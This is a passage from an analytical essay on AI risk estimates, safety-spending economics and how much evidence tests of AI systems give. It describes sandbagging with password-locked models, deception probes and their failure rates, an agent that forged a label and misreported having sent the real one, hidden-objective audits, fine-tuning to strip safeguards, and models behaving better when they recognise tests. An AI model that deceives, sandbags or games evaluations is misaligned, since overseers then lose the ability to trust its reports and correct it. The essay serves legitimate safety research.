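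If she lowered her estimate to 5%, the wait would fall to seven months and the other answers would not change. Her prior matters much less here than her views about risk aversion, the future and whose lives count. Two people with the same prior could easily disagree about those, and they could not find out who was right by testing an AI system. Whether AI could halve mortality, however, is a factual question, and in Jones's model with θ of 3, halving mortality raises the cut-off from 1.9% to 26.5%.

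## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

Paying for more safety research would cost far less than refusing to build very powerful AI. If the cost is small enough compared with the loss of everyone's life, the action threshold could be below nearly every published estimate of the risk. People with very different priors could then agree to spend the money. Several economists and philosophers argue that the threshold is this low, but their conclusions depend heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

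### The value of a smaller risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but he thinks economists can treat extinction like any other risk of death. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a typical American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

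His model assumes that someone will build the AI, and that any catastrophe would come as a single event about ten years from now. Until then, people can spend part of their income to reduce the risk. Whether they should spend anything depends on two quantities.

*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to reduce the risk as far as money can. In the main example, the risk is 1% without any spending, and money can remove at most half of it. A 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption today, but about 120 after allowing for discounting and for the years they will have lived before the danger arrives. Willingness to pay is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 × 120, or 0.6 years of income.

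*Effectiveness* measures how much risk the spending removes. Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the reducible risk. Since people can spend for ten years, he puts effectiveness at 0.5 × 10, or 5. Spending something is then better than spending nothing if:

Effectiveness × willingness to pay > 1

In the main example the product is 3, so people should spend. The product is proportional to the risk, which is 1% in this example, so it falls to the break-even value of 1 when the risk is about 0.33%. These figures are approximate because in the full model each dollar removes a fixed share of the remaining reducible risk, so the first dollars reduce risk the most. The exact expression replaces 0.5 with −ln(1 − 0.5), or 0.69, which raises the product to about 4.2 and lowers the break-even risk to about 0.24%.

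Above that level, recommended spending rises steeply, to 8.3% of GDP every year for a decade if the risk is 0.5% and 15.8% if the risk is 1%. These figures are based only on concern for people alive today. If people also care about one future population as large as the present one, recommended spending at a 1% risk rises to 29.5%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied them at random, including the effectiveness of spending, the share of risk that money can remove and the value of life:

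| Range of risks in the simulations | Simulations with no spending | Simulations with spending of at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| 0 to 10% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Low risks explain only part of the 33.1% of simulations in which people should have spent nothing. He drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2%, so only 12% of the simulations had a risk below 0.24%. In at least 21% of all simulations, the risk was higher and people should still have spent nothing, usually because spending would have reduced it too little.

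### Adding up ten years of cost

The March 2025 version of the paper seems to contain a units error that makes all of these spending figures too high. The paper measures the benefit against one year of income, but people pay the cost in each of ten years.

In the main example, people would give up at most 0.6 years of income to remove all of the reducible risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years of income and remove only two-thirds of that risk. It would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

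If both sides cover the full ten years, the product in the main example falls from 4.2 to 0.42, and the break-even risk rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. Solving the same equation for other levels of risk gives these recommendations, as a share of GDP each year:

| Risk over the decade | Jones's calculation | Counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0% |
| 1% | 16% | 0% |
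| 3% | 27% | 3% |
| 10% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 55% | 33% |
| 95% | 60% | 39% |

The simulation results change too. By a rough recalculation, the share of simulations in which no spending is justified rises from a third to more than four-fifths when the risks range up to 2%, and from an eighth to about half when they range up to 10%. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

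More than a few priors fall below even his original break-even point. The model uses the risk over about a decade, while many published estimates cover the period to 2100. Spread evenly, the median superforecaster's 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade, which is too low to justify any spending in either column. The median AI expert in the same tournament expected about half a percent per decade between 2030 and 2050, which is enough to justify spending in the first column but not in the second. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade is high enough in both.

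Safety research may still be worth its cost at a 1% risk, because this result depends on a guess about how effective the spending is, and that guess is pessimistic about the first few projects. In the main example, spending 1% of a year's US GDP, about $280 billion, would remove only 0.7% of the reducible risk. If spending were ten times as effective, the break-even risk would return to 0.24% even with all ten years of cost included. The best level of spending at a 1% risk would then be about 2% of GDP a year.

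Current spending is far below every positive figure in the table. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists the budgets of charitable funders, including more than $60 million from Longview in 2025 and a planned $100 million from Macroscopic. 1% of US GDP is thousands of times either budget, though companies and governments also pay for safety work. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." That could well be true even if the right number is much less than 1% of GDP.

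### Would even the most optimistic pay 10%?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner write that even someone with Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption, every year forever, to avoid it. If they are right, almost everyone should favour spending far more on safety.

But the calculation behind the 10% willingness to pay uses a probability of extinction of about 2%, rather than LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%. It starts when AI has already taken control, so it includes only the last two steps of the previous section's illustration of his view: a 1% chance that the AI's goals are wrong from the start, and otherwise a 1% chance that they go wrong later, here after 50 years. The illustration reached 0.01% by also including a 1 in 200 chance that such AI arrives and takes over.

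With log utility and the growth and discount rates in the paper's main example, the planner would give up 25% of consumption each year to eliminate the 2% risk. Restoring the factor of 200 reduces this to about 0.14%, or roughly $80 a year instead of $14,000 for an American with average consumption of $56,000. That is still a substantial sum across a whole country, so the argument still supports spending on safety, but it no longer supports the 10% figure.

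The 25% might be the right number for deciding how much to pay when a takeover is about to happen, but by then it might be too late to buy much safety.

Willingness to pay is also only an upper limit on sensible spending. Growiec and Prettner calculate what people would pay for a guarantee that removes the danger completely, but no such guarantee is available. A research programme that would remove a tenth of the risk is worth roughly a tenth as much. Their comparison with actual spending shows that people would pay a great deal for safety, but not how much safety more spending would produce.

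### A case based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from a specific list of projects, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

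With a world population of less than 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits exceed the costs even though the calculation leaves out every other country and almost every future person.

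These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a typical value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of the money on their list is for preventing pandemics, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion. With the same cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. How demanding that is depends on the prior:

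| Risk of AI catastrophe over the decade | Share of that risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | impossible |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.015% |

Here the threshold could lie below most priors. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should support spending $10 billion if they believe it would remove at least 1/65 of that risk. Someone at 0.01% would have to be quite optimistic about safety research to support it, and someone at one in a million should oppose it even if it would eliminate the risk.

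The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across an enormous number of worlds like ours, the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, and acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than they give. In Jones's main example, spending the same share of GDP would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much. Part of the gap may arise because Shulman and Thornley's list of projects covers three dangers and starts with those that look unusually good value. But the two papers use similar values of life and similar risks, so most of the difference between them comes from how much risk they assume spending can remove.

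### Why the reducible risk matters more

In Jones's equation, the total risk and the share of it that money can remove appear only as a product. A 1% risk of which half is removable therefore justifies the same spending as a 50% risk of which one part in 100 is removable. Someone who is almost certain of disaster but believes the problem is too hard to solve may have less reason to pay for research than someone who thinks disaster is unlikely.

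For example, suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 90% and thinks a research programme would lower it to 89.9%. An optimist puts the risk at 2% and thinks the programme would halve it. The optimist expects ten times the benefit, although the two p(doom) estimates alone would suggest that the pessimist expects more.

The level of risk still limits the benefit of a safety programme, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. A very low prior can therefore rule out a precaution, however well it works. A precaution also has to reduce the risk to be worth funding, even if the prior is very high.

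*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's takes for granted that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people. Someone who sees a 10% chance of such an AI, and a 30% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, should enter the risk in the equation as 3%, not 10%. When all ten years of cost are included, this change lowers recommended spending in Jones's main example from 16% to 3% of GDP.

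### Is it enough to know that the risk is above 1%?

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, makes the same argument informally. The post claims that AI is the only danger with more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If so, AI is the most important such risk whether its probability is 1% or 99%, and people should work on much the same projects in either case. The post asks readers to name a project that would be worth considering at one end of that range but not at the other.

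A reader who works on setting priorities disagreed strongly, and would rather have a reliable value for p(doom) than billions of dollars to reduce the risk. The number affects how much to spend on AI compared with other problems, and how long companies should delay a release for safety testing. It can also determine whether a policy, such as racing to build advanced AI before a rival does, is good or harmful.

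Suppose racing makes an accidental catastrophe a fifth more likely but eliminates a 5% chance that a hostile rival gains control of the technology. If control by the rival would be half as bad as the catastrophe, racing is worthwhile when the risk of an accident without racing is below 12.5%. Two people who put that risk at 2% and 50% would disagree about whether to race, even though both would consider AI the most important danger.

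The post's author replied that a 1% chance of extinction should already make researchers, companies and governments very cautious. That may be right, but in several of the models in the previous section, building the AI was the better choice at 1% and refusing was better at 50%. Being cautious therefore doesn't settle the largest decisions, such as whether to build the AI.

Other readers questioned the 1% figure. One asked whether it referred to the next 10 years or the next 80, and whether the true figure might be closer to 0.1%. The same reader pointed out that the biggest risk is not necessarily the best one to spend money on, because the benefit also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. The author agreed that this matters but knew of no work estimating that effect for different safety projects.

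What remains of the argument is agreement on direction, which lasts until spending reaches the level that the least worried person prefers.

Even if people agree to spend more on safety, they still have to decide who should pay. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that earlier work found taxes fall short when developers have different beliefs about the risk. Governments may agree on how much safety they want and still have to deal with a company that doesn't believe the danger is real.

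### Big stakes and tiny probabilities

The general principle behind these arguments, which Price (2023) gives in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. In the terms used here, a larger M lowers the action threshold F/(F + M). Price wrote the paper after an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday." He thinks the editors couldn't have had enough expertise to dismiss the danger as confidently as such a large loss requires.

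Price compares the editors with the managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, overruling engineers who warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species.

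Such a low threshold makes sense for cheap precautions. If we value 8 billion lives at $10 million each, removing a risk of 1 in 10 million is worth about $8 billion. That would pay for a good deal of research and inspection, but it would not make up for giving up a technology that might double everyone's income. A risk of that size can therefore justify an investigation without justifying a ban. Price's principle is about which risks to take seriously, and people can accept it without agreeing on any expensive policy.

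The usual objection is called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause an enormous disaster if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always describe a disaster large enough to outweigh your doubts. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high, anyone can seemingly justify any demand by inventing a terrible enough outcome.

Price replies that we should consider the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer for someone who already accepts a risk of 1% or 10%, but it is less persuasive to a sceptic who thinks the real probability is tiny. Price accepts that there are major experts on both sides, but argues that those who want to dismiss the danger need a much stronger case, because their mistake would be much worse. That is reasonable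 when the precaution is cheap, but the sceptic can also ask for strong evidence before accepting a very expensive one.

A second reply is to put a finite value on the loss. In Jones's main example, people should spend nothing if the risk is only 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley have a similar reason for leaving distant generations out of their calculation. They think a government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk. It could end up building self-sustaining underground colonies, or paying researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose only very small dangers. Because voters would not accept this, Shulman and Thornley propose basing government policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to lower the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much as the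 more extreme policy would.

With their cautious figures, lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million over the decade is worth about $500 million to Americans now alive. A government that used this method would not pay $10 billion for that reduction. Someone who also counted a thousand future people for every living person, and weighted them all equally, would value it at about $500 billion and would pay. The two can disagree about the spending even if they agree on the probability of catastrophe and on how much the money would reduce it.

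## How much evidence tests of AI systems can supply

Withholding a model can be expensive, so people with very different priors are unlikely to agree on whether to withhold it unless they have evidence about the model itself. The three people in the earlier release example would all withhold the model if a test result had a likelihood ratio above about 10, and all release it if the ratio was below 0.01. Some real tests seem to give ratios well above 10, but a ratio below 0.01 is much harder to get.

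### What a model can do

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a simulated company network to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

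One success would have been enough to show that the model had this ability, because a model without it would almost never get through 32 steps by luck. Someone who had put the probability that it did at 0.01% should now be nearly certain, unless they suspect a fault in the test. Examiners can look for faults by reading the model's commands and checking whether it took over the network.

The same success is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. If half of the models that would fail against a well-defended bank could still finish the simulation, then finishing it would at most double the odds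 that a model could break into the bank.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A model with a 30% chance of finishing a task on each attempt would fail ten times in a row only 3% of the time, so ten failures are good evidence against an ability that strong. A model with a 10% chance would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so ten failures would reduce the odds that a model has that ability by a factor of less than 3. If the chance is 1%, ten failures are almost no evidence against the ability, yet an attacker who made 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

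More attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that a reassuring failure can soon be out of date, although it doesn't prove that the April version could have finished the simulation.

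A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect this. One team trained two of five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed as well as they could, but some of the five had odd habits meant to cause confusion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. It identified one of the two and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

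On those counts, an accusation would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it would be evidence of innocence. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from their games. But the result is no reason to trust an accusation. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

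Sandbagging was easier to undo than to detect. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. A company could train every model this way before testing it, without deciding which ones to suspect, and a failed test would then be stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. Harmless models sometimes improved too, which makes sandbagging harder to detect but doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to restore than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

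### Detecting deceptive answers

It is harder to test whether a model is inclined to deceive people than whether it can attack a network. A false answer could be an honest mistake, and a model that lies only when it matters could still answer test questions truthfully.

One approach uses a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a *linear probe*, which scores each answer for deception by taking a weighted sum of these numbers. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), researchers pair the same factual statement with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be deceptive, then choose the weights that best distinguish the two cases. They leave out the end of each statement so that the probe has to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement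 is true.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) repeated the method and caught 86.7% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of deception by 87 (0.867/0.01), and a pass divides them by 7.4 (0.99/0.133).

The ratio of 87 depends on the probe flagging only 1% of responses to everyday requests unrelated to deception. Natarajan and colleagues note that these probes often flag fiction and role-play. If the probe flagged 10% of honest answers in the situations that matter, the ratio would be about 9.

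A probe can also become worse at detecting deception when the type of deception changes. Natarajan and colleagues measured this with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The original probe scored above 0.96 on tasks such as concealing insider trading. A probe of the same kind averaged 0.689 when Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten sets of answers from a smaller model. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set in which the model had an incentive to contradict facts it knew.

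An AUC doesn't determine a likelihood ratio, but we can estimate one by assuming that the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width. If 1% of honest answers are wrongly flagged, an AUC of 0.96 then corresponds to catching 56% of deceptive answers, a likelihood ratio of 56. An AUC of 0.689 corresponds to catching 5%, a ratio of 5. Choosing the best wording of the instructions for each set in hindsight raised the average AUC to 0.797, a ratio of about 12. Probes trained on answers from the same set they were tested on had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A probe can therefore work very well when researchers already have examples of the deception they are looking for.

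*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied false reports by AI agents working in email, shopping and similar applications. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. It wrote a fake one, sent that, and told the user it had sent the real label. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to spot such reports. The probes caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate and 56.8% at a 2% rate.

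The false-alarm rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run, and a run averages 16 turns. Dividing the detection rates by the false-alarm rates therefore gives ratios that are too high, 19 and 28. If false alarms on different turns are independent, a rate of 2% per turn means that 28% of honest 16-turn runs set off at least one. The ratio for a whole run is then only about 2. At 1% per turn, it is 1.3. If false alarms cluster in a few runs, the ratios would be somewhat higher.

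A similar problem arises when people use a detector of deceptive answers to judge a whole model. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest model would trigger about 10 flags in 1,000 answers, and a model that lied once would trigger about 10.9. A flag could therefore be strong evidence about a single answer but almost no evidence about whether the model ever lies.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

Investigators can also examine a whole model for a hidden objective. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue one, then asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. Every team examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the experiment did not measure the false-alarm rate. The result suggests that a dangerous model might escape such an audit a quarter of the time. If so,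 a clean audit would divide the odds of danger by at most 4.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The investigator made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. Its success rate was 35.5% with ordinary conversation and 58% with the most useful tool, which generated many different openings for the model to continue. On the most difficult group of models, its average success rate across tools was 22%.

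Even if audits like these never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would divide the odds that a model misbehaves by at most 2.4 with the best tool, and by 1.3 at the average detection rate for the difficult group. False alarms are likely, because an investigator who must make ten guesses will also make them about a harmless model. When one tool adjusted the models' activations to make them more honest, the models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour.

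AI companies let customers *fine-tune* a model, meaning train it further on their own data, and some customers could use this to remove its safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI auditor on both harmful and harmless fine-tunes. The auditor inspected the data, questioned the model before and after the training, and gave it a risk score. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

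| Detector | Caught | False alarms | A flag multiplies the odds by | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on answers (Casademunt and colleagues) | 86.7% | 1% | 87 | 7.4 |
| Probe on agents, per run (Zhang and colleagues) | 56.8% | about 28% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Audit of fine-tunes (Egler and colleagues) | 56.2% | 1% | 56 | 2.3 |

Taken at face value, a flag from the fine-tuning auditor would persuade anyone with a prior above 0.02% to withhold the model. But the 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless fine-tunes, audited 20 times each. Even if 45% of harmless fine-tunes reliably set off the auditor, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in 20. The result also varied a lot with the auditor's tools. Without being able to run Python code, it caught only 4.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-alarm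 rate, though at a 5% rate it caught almost as many as it had with Python.

With another set of tools, the auditor had a detection rate of 45.3% and raised no false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero, so this result doesn't establish an infinite likelihood ratio. As a rule of thumb, if n independent harmless cases produce no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 3/n. To show that a detector with a 56% detection rate has a likelihood ratio of at least 100, researchers would therefore need to test it on about 530 different harmless models without a false alarm.

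### How well planted behaviour stands in for the natural kind

Researchers plant bad behaviour in models so that they know what a detection method should find. The detection rates they measure may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, which may make planted behaviour easier to find. Taylor and colleagues give a reason why it could be harder to find. They trained their models to underperform without thinking it through in writing, while a model that worked out such a plan for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning.

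In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that researchers yet have the examples they need to evaluate such a detector. The most worrying kind of deception is strategic, meaning that a model tries to create a false belief to serve some goal. A stick insect deceives birds without trying to make them believe anything, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something similar. Researchers often get models to lie by placing them in a fictional scenario, where it can be unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or just playing the part.

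Casademunt and colleagues used Chinese models that developers had trained to censor political subjects, so the researchers did not have to plant anything. The models often made false claims about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had the information. Asking a model to judge its own answer, as if another model had written it, worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. This is encouraging, but such censorship may have little in common with a plan to mislead developers.

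Uncertainty about detection rates affects a pass more than a flag. Suppose the probe catches only 20% of natural deception instead of 86.7%, with false alarms still at 1%. A flag would multiply the odds by 20 instead of 87, which is still above 10. A pass would divide the odds by 1.2 instead of 7.4, making it nearly worthless. Errors in the false-alarm rate affect a flag more than a pass, but researchers can measure that rate on ordinary models, provided most of those models are harmless.

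### The ceiling on a positive result

Any test can have faults that its published error rates don't include. A script may score the answers wrongly, or an examiner may mix up two models. Write e for the probability of a fault that produces a positive result whatever the AI is like. When there is no such fault, the test flags a share s of dangerous models and a share f of harmless ones. Then:

Likelihood ratio of a flag = (e + (1 − e)s) / (e + (1 − e)f)

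The ratio's numerator can't exceed 1 and its denominator can't be less than e, so the ratio can't exceed 1/e. If e is 1%, the limit is 100 even for a test that is otherwise perfect, and the probe's ratio falls from 87 to 44. At a cost ratio of 1/100, someone with a prior of 0.01% would need a ratio of 100, the most the test could supply, to be persuaded to withhold the model. Even then, they would think it 99% likely that the test was faulty. Someone with a prior of one in a million could reasonably ignore even the best possible result.

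*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies similar reasoning to reports that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, its overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The possibility of error matters most when a claimed probability is extreme, and it lowers very high probabilities as well as raising very low ones.

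Evidence from science and medicine suggests that 1% is a reasonable guess for e. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. A careful team can reduce e by checking a surprising result, especially when there is a physical or digital record to inspect. A completed attack on a network is such good evidence partly because it can be checked in this way. A high score from a probe is harder to check, because there may be no independent way to find out whether the model meant to deceive.

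Repeating a test removes only the errors that vary from one run to the next. The invented test in the release example flagged 90% of dangerous models and 4.5% of harmless ones. Suppose its ordinary errors are independent from run to run, but there is a 1% chance of a fault that affects every run:

| Flags in a row | Ratio with no shared fault | Ratio with a 1% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
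| 2 | 400 | 68 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 73 |

Three flags from this test together give a ratio of only 73, so they should not persuade the developer in the section on medicine, who needed a ratio of at least 400.

Adding a different test helps more than repeating the same one, because its faults may be unrelated. If two tests each have an independent 1% chance of a fault that produces a false result, together they can multiply the odds by at most 10,000, which could raise someone's probability from 0.01% to 50%. Ord and colleagues likewise recommend a second, independent argument. But tests that look different can share a source of error. For example, Zhang and colleagues used the same language model to decide which reports were deceptive and to write some of the training examples for their probes. If that model's classification of deception is wrong, the probes may reproduce the error.

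### The limit on reassurance

The reassurance a pass can provide is also limited. If a dangerous model passes with probability m, the likelihood ratio of a pass (dangerous to harmless) is at least m, because a harmless model passes with probability at most 1. A pass therefore divides the odds of danger by at most 1/m.

If m is 10%, a pass lowers the odds of danger by a factor of 10 at most. After a tenfold reduction, someone with a prior of 95% would still put the probability of danger at 66%. At a cost ratio of 1/100, they would need the odds to fall by a factor of 1,900 before agreeing to release the model, and the researcher with a prior of 50% would need a factor of 100. The best pass in the table above lowers the odds by a factor of 7.4.

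Three independent tests with m at 10% would together supply a factor of at most 1,000, and a fourth would raise the limit to 10,000. But more tests can't help with models that hide from all of them, as in the earlier example. The person at 95% would be satisfied only if such models made up less than about 0.05% of all dangerous models, and the researcher only if they made up less than 1%. Nobody can measure such a share without a collection of naturally dangerous models to test.

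The strength of evidence required also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm were a tenth as bad as a miss, the necessary factors would be 190 and 10, and several good, independent tests might be enough for the researcher. If the two errors are weighted as they were originally, tests of disposition can plausibly lead all three people to withhold a model, but are much less likely to lead all three to release one.

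### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each major company did best. These scores measure how well a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, which it may not do unprompted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested during its tasks, though they may have noticed without mentioning it.

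The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed how often the models took covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual.

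If recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, a pass can be much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a dangerous model recognises 60% of tests and behaves well in all of them, and the remaining tests each have a 90% chance of catching it. The model then passes a test with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%, so a pass divides the odds that the model is dangerous by at most 1.6. Recognition could also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

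*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a model's goals were acceptable, because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was sensible if a dangerous model would have been almost as likely to behave well as a harmless one.

Researchers are looking for ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. In one experiment, they trained a model to do this, then adjusted its activations until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was, so they could tell when the adjustment had worked. With an ordinary model, nobody knows what the adjustment should reveal, so good behaviour afterwards could mean either that the model is harmless or that the adjustment failed.

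## What people with different estimates have agreed to do

Tests of AI systems rarely provide enough evidence for people with very different priors to reach the same decision. Companies, governments and researchers have still agreed on some precautions, including a few designed for people who can't agree on the risk.

### Agreeing on the trigger instead of the risk

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

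His main example is a model that could advise a terrorist on making a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger might be a model that gives someone with a college education but no relevant expertise more than a 10% chance of succeeding with $50,000 and six months. The developer could then release the model only if determined users could not get this advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

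Someone who thinks this capability is imminent can expect the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little except the tests. As with the inspection law discussed earlier, the decision about safeguards does not depend on the probability that such a model will ever exist, though that probability still affects whether the tests are worth running. If a year of testing costs $2 million and would save $1 billion on average if the capability appears that year, testing is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of it appearing that year above 0.2%.

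By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that a group of prominent researchers who wanted "evidence-based" AI policy had proposed something very similar.

People who accept a trigger may not honour it, however. Sceptics may accept one because they expect no model ever to reach it, and they then have a reason to reinterpret it when one does. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause if AI systems seemed to behave deceptively or pretended to be aligned. The post argues that models have now done these things or come close, so companies should pause. One could reply that nobody made this promise, and that harmless models might also set off such a vague trigger.

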